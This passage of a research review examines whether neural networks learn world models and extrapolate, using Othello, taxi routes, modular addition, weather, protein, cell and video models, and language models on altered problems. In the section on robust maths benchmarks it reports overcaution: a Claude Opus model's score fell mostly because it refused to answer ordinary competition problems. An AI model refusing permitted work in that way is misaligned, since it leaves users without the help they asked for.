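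This is partly because two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. The fine-tuned networks tended to give such boards similar values, as if the legal moves were what mattered. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

A similar pattern appeared in a much simpler world, a line of two to five positions. At each step an agent moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't step off either end. All the networks predicted legal moves perfectly on the five-position line, but their bias towards the true position, strong on the shortest lines, weakened as positions were added. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.483 for treating equal positions alike, compared with 0.268 for an untrained one.

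Legal moves may explain some of this decline. Each position on a line of three has its own set of legal moves, but on a line of five the three middle positions all allow every move, so a network that groups positions by their legal moves will not distinguish them. The transformer also did worse than the other designs, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. That summary has to distinguish the middle positions, or it would later be wrong about when the agent reaches an end. A transformer has access to the whole sequence at every step and only needs to compute whether the agent is at an end now.

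These results are consistent with the editing experiments, which test how the trained network chooses its moves, whereas the inductive bias probe tests what it learns when fine-tuned. The Othello network's activity also contains information besides the board, such as which discs the last move flipped, and fine-tuning could use any of it to predict a new quantity. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a related argument that the Othello evidence supports the claim that the network uses a representation within the game, but not the claim that it can acquire new ones.

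### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues asked whether a network can learn a street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and the direction taken at every intersection, such as north or east. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on "noisy" shortest routes (computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic) and one on random walks.

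All three networks passed the usual tests. The next turn they predicted was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and destination.

However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a network whose next-step predictions are exactly right everywhere has recovered all the rules. But a network that is almost always right may be far from recovering them.

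They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any directions possible after one must be possible after the other. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and checking whether the network could still reach the destination by legal turns. In this table, 1 is a perfect score.

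| Training routes | Current location | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent.

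Vafa, Chen and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions, and some would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional errors in the routes couldn't account for this. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The network trained on noisy routes may have scored low partly because it predicted well. A driver's route so far gives some information about traffic, so a good forecast should depend on that route even when the location and destination are the same. This explanation doesn't apply to random walks, where the network still failed half the time.

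Success with detours is also an imperfect sign that a network has a coherent map. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network trained on them has to extrapolate at every detour, whereas random walks include wrong turns of all kinds. The random-walk network implied an impossible map, yet 97 per cent of its routes were valid even when half its turns were open to replacement. This seems to be because its training data included similar situations, so it did not need a coherent map.

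Vafa, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast when they applied their tests to both of the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, and almost all its games stayed legal despite forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games are less varied, because experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches. But the championship network also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

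### Addition on a circle

Freeborn's example of addition modulo 113 is the clearest case of a network finding a general method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had earlier trained a one-layer transformer on this task, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, and found that it adds them by adding angles (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

An ordinary clock face, which is addition modulo 12, shows how this works. To add 9 and 5:

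1. **Turn the numbers into angles.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. **Combine the angles.** The cosine of the sum is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine of the sum is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.
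3. **Score every possible answer.** The score for an answer c is the cosine of the difference between 60 degrees and 30c degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The highest score gives 2, which is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the number after it 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network avoids this by using five circles. A full turn of each circle is 113 steps, and adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2.

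Nanda, Chan and colleagues confirmed this by editing the output. When they removed the parts that vary at these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, its predictions slightly improved.

The general method developed gradually, although the improvement in test scores was sudden. For about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circles, while its score on the withheld pairs hardly changed. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, then removed what the network had memorised, and the score rose sharply. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". The jump did not happen without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity.

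*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in another network, which generates images of the answers. But networks don't always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms.

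Nobody can test this network on numbers outside its trained range, because it receives each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols and has none for 113 or 200. The test pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers, and each number comes first in about 34 training pairs. Correct answers on the test pairs show generalisation to unseen cases, but they require much less extrapolation than predicting the orbit of a planet around a heavier star.

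Networks did worse on a harder test within the training range. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained five transformers on about 92 per cent of all pairs, more than in an earlier experiment that withheld 20 per cent at random. The missing pairs formed a solid square in the addition table, centred on 29 + 29. Every number in the square also appeared in training pairs outside it, so the circle method should have worked for the missing pairs, but the networks were much less accurate there. Whether a network learns a method that works for a given pair seems to depend on whether the training data include similar pairs.

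Ordinary addition can be tested outside the training range because a network can read longer numbers one digit at a time. *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) reports that transformers trained on three-digit sums ignore the thousands digit of longer numbers, so they give 579 for 1,234 + 2,345. Like the doctored law of free fall, this rule fits the training data perfectly but gives wrong answers outside its range.

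### What counts as a learned world model

These networks differ in ways that a simple yes or no would miss. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition that helps to sort them. A network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, turns its internal activity into a simplified state of the world. They then add conditions:

- The model is **learned** if no equally simple function can get the same state directly from the input.
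- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function can get the state from the output.
- It is **causal** if the state accounts for some aspect of the output, and **causally complete** if it determines the output entirely.
- It is **local** if it works only for some of the situations the network handles.

The definition concerns how a network works inside, so a program that played noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored list of moves would not have a world model.

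Othello gives the strongest evidence of a model that is both emergent and causal, because a list of legal moves doesn't directly give the whole board, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. That representation can't account for every prediction, since the network sometimes computes the legal moves before it computes the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the network as combining a world model with brittle heuristics.

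The taxi networks represent the current intersection, but the tests on them used only the routes they produced, so those tests can't show whether the representation is causal. Even if it is, the definition covers only the present state, not the results of actions. A network could therefore satisfy it by representing the car's location correctly and the streets leading away from it incorrectly.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a network trained on modular addition may have a causally complete model. That model is less clearly emergent, because a weighted sum of the network's output scores gives the same sines and cosines as its internal circles. So the most complete model is also the closest to the answer its network was trained to give. None of the conditions requires a model to hold outside the training distribution, so that has to be tested separately.

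### When a shared rule wins

Several studies from 2026 look at what makes a network learn one rule instead of many special cases. The amount of data is one factor. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had networks learn addition modulo 97 from only 20 per cent of the pairs, because with larger shares they generalise without a long period of memorisation first.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compares rule learning with memorisation within one task. The network had to produce a long table that followed a rule, then a short random string that it could only memorise. With many training examples, it learned the long table before the short string. But learning from more examples of the rule took many more training steps, perhaps because the network also had more individual cases to fit.

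Learning a dominant rule can also make real exceptions harder to learn. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained networks on categories that mostly followed a simple rule. The networks passed 60 per cent accuracy on the ordinary cases after a median of 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144. People also learned the ordinary cases first. When training started with simple cases, the networks' accuracy on the exceptions dropped to about 22 per cent because they applied the rule to those cases too.

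Related tasks can encourage a shared representation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on several variants of Othello at once. A probe trained on one variant could edit the network's internal representation of the board in another almost as well as that variant's own probe, so the networks had not built a separate representation for each variant. Where the rules conflicted, a small, identifiable part of the network handled the difference.

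But training on another rule can help or hinder generalisation, depending on how many examples of each rule are used. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) varied these amounts for two rules. A transformer trained on 30 per cent of the second rule's examples and none of the first's generalised on the second rule, but adding just 5 per cent of the first rule's examples stopped it from doing so. Larger amounts could help. Training on 30 per cent of the first rule's examples was not enough for the transformer to generalise on that rule, but became enough when half of the second rule's examples were added.

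## Tests of scientific prediction systems outside their training data

The networks that learned Othello, street maps and modular addition worked in small worlds with exact rules. Learning systems now also make predictions about weather, proteins and living cells, which are messier, and forecasters and biologists use some of these systems. To test whether the systems can extrapolate, researchers mainly either remove a kind of case from the training data and test on it, or change an input in a way that should change the answer according to known physics or biology.

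Failures in such tests are easier to interpret than successes. A system that has learned a general mechanism should still predict well under any change the mechanism covers, so a failure is evidence that it hasn't learned one, unless something else in the test caused the failure. A success may only mean that the training data contained similar cases from elsewhere.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

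FourCastNet is a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each forecast as the input for the next. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained it without strong tropical cyclones. They removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data.

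To check whether the smaller amount of data was the problem, they trained another version on a dataset of the same size that included the strong storms but left out other moments at random. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The versions that had strong storms in their training data forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they underestimated it. In the version trained without them, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it was about as good as the others at forecasting the storms' tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

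The model's training data included equally low pressures in cyclones outside the tropics, but these examples didn't help it with tropical cyclones. Cyclones outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The relation between pressure and wind also differs between the two types.

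Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of FourCastNet, one without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Each version correctly forecast that the test storms would intensify in the region where it had seen no strong cyclones, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as the fully trained model. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, although location is implicit in its inputs.

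Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the force towards a cyclone's centre has to balance the effects of the circulating wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. For example, with a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre and a latitude of 20 degrees, the surface must rise by about 5 metres per kilometre.

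The storms in ERA5 follow this law. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the fully trained model came no closer to it than the version trained without strong storms. A model can therefore forecast a cyclone's intensity fairly well without getting this law right. Because both versions departed from the law, that departure can't explain why only one of them failed.

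### A record rainfall in Dubai

In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours around Dubai, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data of the leading AI weather models was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast about 25.

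GraphCast and AIFS could have generalized from weaker storms near Dubai to stronger ones, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation, using the term more narrowly than usual. The models could also have generalized from stronger storms of the same type elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north.

To test whether GraphCast had relied on similar storms outside Dubai, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered records in which those storms never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain. The fine-tuned model forecast only slightly more than 30 millimetres for Dubai, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. The researchers conclude that GraphCast's success came from translocation, meaning that it applied what it had learned from storms elsewhere to Dubai.

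The experiment shows that GraphCast applies what it learns elsewhere to Dubai. It is less convincing evidence that the model couldn't have extrapolated from weaker storms, because the altered records show very moist, vigorous storms producing little rain. A model that had learned the correct relation between moisture and rainfall would have had to unlearn it. Leaving the strong storms out, as in the cyclone experiment, avoids this problem, but it would have meant retraining GraphCast from scratch, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

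GraphCast also underestimated rainfall that was well within its training range. The five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 each produced at least 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres. Its training data included a storm that produced 126 millimetres.

This is partly because of how training measures error. If a forecast puts a small patch of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, it is wrong both where the rain fell and where it was predicted to fall. A smoother forecast with a lower peak can get a better score. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 millimetres when made only one day ahead, which suggests that smoothing, more than the lack of local examples, had kept its five-day forecast low.

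### Broken records and newer weather models

A larger test gave a less favourable result than the Dubai storm. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the cases in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their location and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES, a leading physics-based model, on temperature in general, but HRES was better on all three kinds of record at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts for each location were loosely capped.

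Many of these temperatures would be ordinary somewhere else, so translocation evidently doesn't always work. Smoothing may again account for some of the error, because each AI model tested produced a single forecast close to the average of what might happen. Zhang and colleagues suspect that newer models, which produce many possible forecasts, have the same weakness, but they didn't test any.

The newer models are much better at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them with a physics-based system on 178 storms. One of them, FGN, forecast location better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Its winds were still too weak, but its storms had nearly the right relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in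 the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable separately, so it never directly rewarded getting that relation right.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, also improved forecasts of intensity, using a model trained on global weather and nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised hurricane model.

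Giving the model better examples of strong storms closes much of the practical gap. But neither study removed strong storms from the training data, so we still don't know whether the newer models can forecast a storm stronger than any they have learned from. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that AI models generally still miss more cases of extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead than the leading physics-based model does, although recent AI models have narrowed the gap.

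Some systems have also succeeded under changed conditions. Sun and colleagues' cyclone paper cites work by Hakim and Masanam in which AI weather models predicted how the atmosphere would respond to small local disturbances very different from any pattern in the training data. This is closer to testing an intervention than ordinary forecasting is.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an AI model of the ocean on the climate of 6,000 years ago, which did not require inputs far outside the training range. It found that the model reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but struggled with interactions in the ocean's interior. The researchers also compared the model at different stages of training and found that a lower average error didn't guarantee better results on the ancient climate.

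### Proteins with altered binding sites

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. "Co-folding" models such as AlphaFold3 predict the protein's shape at the same time as the position of the attached molecule, called a ligand. On one standard test, AlphaFold3 put the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81 per cent of cases. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

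Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered proteins and ligands in ways that should prevent them from binding. Their main example was the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids help hold ATP in the binding pocket. They replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP and gave the altered sequences to four models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay bound.

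| Change | Probability of binding in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | ATP in the pocket |
| Contacts replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | ATP still in the pocket |
| Contacts replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0.00 | Two models keep ATP fully in the pocket; the others move it but keep it close |
| Contacts replaced by amino acids with very different properties | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket |
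| ATP's phosphates replaced by positively charged groups | 0.00 | Little change at first; two models partly move the ligand at the highest charge |

The glycine test is weaker evidence against the prediction system than it looks, because ATP was still in the pocket 42 per cent of the time in the simulation. The other changes are stronger evidence because the simulation ruled out binding.

The models arguably had no good way to answer, because they learn from structures in which the ligand does bind and always have to put it somewhere. But that doesn't explain why some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is impossible wherever the ligand goes. Masters and colleagues also found that the models could give quite high confidence scores to physically impossible structures.

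CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a protein and inhibitor that were not. Three of the four models again placed the ligand in nearly the same position after every change. The researchers then altered 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among its high-confidence predictions, the share that placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its original position fell from 78 per cent to between 42 and 52 per cent, depending on the change. The alterations affected the predictions, but far less than they should have.

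This is probably because these models also receive the sequences and structures of related proteins. If someone changes only a few amino acids, a database search will probably return the same relatives, leaving much of the input unchanged.

The models responded to some chemical changes, though not necessarily by following the right rule. Masters and colleagues also added methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to an enzyme. AlphaFold3 moved the sugar out of the binding pocket gradually as the number of groups rose. Chai-1 moved it out after the first one, which the researchers describe as the expected response. However, their own simulation gives an 81 per cent probability of binding with one methyl group and only 6 per cent with two, so Chai-1 reacted too early.

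Work on protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences alone, is more encouraging. Posner and colleagues cite studies of one such model, ESM-2, in which researchers separated the network's internal activity into simpler features. Some of these matched known binding sites, though nobody had labelled the sites during training. This is good evidence that sequence prediction can lead a network to represent something biologically important. But a feature that responds to a binding site could still rely on resemblance among related proteins. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the feature disappears when they destroy the site.

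Newer co-folding models have not clearly fixed the problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared AlphaFold3 with Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Both had limited accuracy in predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, particularly for very disruptive mutations.

*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* includes a real drug as an example, so the objection about impossible test cases doesn't apply. Zovegalisib binds to the protein PI3Kα in a hidden pocket away from the ATP site. Every model tested placed it in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from the correct position, although most predicted the protein's overall shape correctly.

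*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found the same when Boltz-2 was used to pick out molecules that bind. Boltz-2 matched or beat a demanding physics-based method on one protein and did worse than basic docking software on another.

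A model with these weaknesses can still be useful. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* used the model to find molecules that form a chemical bond with their target. However, its AlphaFold3 score showed no apparent relation to how strongly a molecule binds, and in the paper's view it is not yet suitable for predicting which of several similar proteins a molecule will prefer.

### Switching genes on and off

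Foundation models of cells learn from measurements of gene expression, which is how actively a cell uses each gene, in millions of cells. Some are meant to predict the effects of a perturbation, in which a researcher switches a gene on or off. A perturbation is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so a model that represents how genes regulate one another should predict its effects well.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. They used an experiment in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. The competition was a simple sum on a logarithmic scale:

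effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B.

If A doubles the expression of another gene and B quadruples it, adding the two effects on a log scale predicts an eightfold increase. This method uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

Adding two genes' separate effects predicts their combined effect well because genes usually act almost independently. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from this sum among 124,000 measured effects, or about 4 per cent. A model of gene regulation ought to have an advantage in these cases, because the sum can't predict any of them. But the deep learning models were no better at identifying them than a rule that predicts no change from any perturbation. The models were especially bad at predicting when two genes would have a larger combined effect than the sum.

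The researchers then tested the models on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the deep learning models they could test consistently predicted better than simply using the average of the perturbed cells. A simple linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different cell type did best. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little, as Woodward's point about correlations would suggest.

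Posner and colleagues cite a study of the attention patterns in two of the foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT. These patterns control how much the network draws on one gene when processing another. The study found that they reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which ones regulate which. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, in which case switching off one of the two would not affect the other.

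Most later tests support the findings of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no single design was best on every dataset and measure.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested a model based on STATE, a newer design, on simulated cells, so the researchers knew exactly how the 128 genes regulated one another. The model got the direction of the main responses largely right, with a correlation of 0.70, but it got their sizes wrong, and its error over all genes was larger than if it had simply predicted the average perturbed cell.

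Another test reverses the task by giving a model the changed gene expression and having it identify the perturbed gene. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that three models built to predict the effects of perturbations did little better than chance at this in cell types missing from their training data.

The results also depend on the choice of measure, because a score averaged over many genes mostly rewards predicting small or typical changes correctly. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks with other measures on which foundation models do better than simple methods, and describes the question as still open.

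### Physics in generated video

Some researchers hope that video generators will learn how the physical world works by learning to produce realistic films of it. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks. In each task, the generator produced a video from a first frame and a description. The researchers measured the motion in the video, such as that of a pendulum, and compared it with what physics requires. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100, and scores varied a lot between tasks. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators capture regularities that go along with physics, such as objects generally falling downwards, but do not enforce physical laws.

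These scores show that the generators often get physics wrong, but they don't measure how well the generators extrapolate. The generators are trained on so much video that it is hard to tell which tasks are outside their training distribution. A generator might do well on pendulums because it has learned how gravity and length determine the swing, or because its training data contained many similar pendulums.

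Simple mechanics allows a cleaner test. A researcher could train a video generator from scratch on clips of balls that all move slowly, then have it continue a clip that starts with a fast one. Without friction, the ball should keep its speed. If the generator slows it to a speed found in its training clips, the error would resemble FourCastNet weakening the storms that were stronger than its training examples.

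Unseen combinations of familiar values need a separate test. For example, the training videos could include small fast balls and large slow ones but no large fast ones. A generator could get large fast balls right by recombining speeds and sizes from the training videos, as the modular addition network did with new pairs of familiar numbers, and still fail at a speed outside the training range.

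## Language models on altered problems and open problems

Researchers could retrain FourCastNet without strong cyclones because they controlled its training data. Few people can do that with a leading language model, and its training text is so large that it is hard to know what is missing. Researchers can instead test the model by changing a rule in a familiar task, so that an answer remembered from the ordinary version is wrong, or by using problems that are unsolved or whose solutions are unpublished.

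### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and changed one condition in each, but kept the solution method the same. In arithmetic, they changed the number base. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 37 is 83. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but memorized base-10 sums don't help.

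They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| GPT-4's instructions | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Reason step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

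To check whether GPT-4 was following the instruction about the base, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number follows a given one. It was right at least 90 per cent of the time in every base, so it was following the instruction but still often added wrongly. Its addition scores depended more on how common a base is than on how close it is to ten. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in 9 and 11.

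The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8 per cent accuracy for ordinary chess, but only 53.6 per cent when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, little better than guessing. Its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense.

The sixteen examples in the last row of the table cannot contain the answers to 1,000 sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to carry at nine once it had seen how. It had something close to a general method but did not reliably use it. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on the altered one, and they conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

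### Longer puzzles and the dispute over them

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on longer versions of four puzzles without changing the rules. The models, from early 2025, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any n, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

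On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero above a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but almost never with eight or more (at least 255 moves). As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

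Occasional slips would not produce such a steep fall. Five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. If a model solves five disks 96 per cent of the time and has the same chance of error at every move, it should solve eight disks about 71 per cent of the time (0.96^(255/31) ≈ 0.71).

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. It made three main objections:

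- **Output limits.** A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross by boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models as failing. This objection is correct, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that has an 11-move solution.
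- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The program is a well-known textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it, but it works for any number of disks. Together, the two papers suggest that these models could state a general method but could not carry out a long series of its steps without running code. Whether that counts as a failure to extrapolate depends on whether the model is allowed to run its own program, as most models now can.

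Later work tries to separate errors in choosing moves from errors in tracking the disks. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write both its move and the resulting position at every step, so that the two kinds of error can be told apart. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for at least some models, accuracy on River Crossing still drops quickly as the puzzle grows.

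### Altered problems in 2026

Many of the older weaknesses have shrunk. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a single clause to the school word problems in GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test from 2024, cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. When the 2026 study added irrelevant material to the same 100 problems, only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. The stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. *GSM-SEM* (2026) still found drops in accuracy, and the largest came when it combined changes of meaning with other changes, such as new numbers.

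*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent. The scores of models with downloadable weights fell much more, and some scored zero on particular alterations. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 per cent, mostly because it refused to answer.

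Tests with invented rules are closer to the base-9 sums. *LastWords* (2026) tested models on six artificial systems for naming numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 made so few errors that the researchers examined each one, and they concluded that their own set-up was at fault. OpenAI's launch page for its next-generation model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

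Open-ended questions about changed conditions were still difficult for the models of early 2026. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested whether models could work out the consequences of a counterfactual premise across several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.62. All the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine more of what follows. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so the scores also depend on what the graders expected.

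Success on these tests is weaker evidence for extrapolation than failure in 2023 was against it. The altered problems have been public for years, and a company can easily generate millions of similar ones for training. If it does, sums in base 9 are no longer outside the training distribution, and an experimenter who wants to test extrapolation has to invent a rule that no training set could contain and let the model find it.

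### Discovering altered laws of physics

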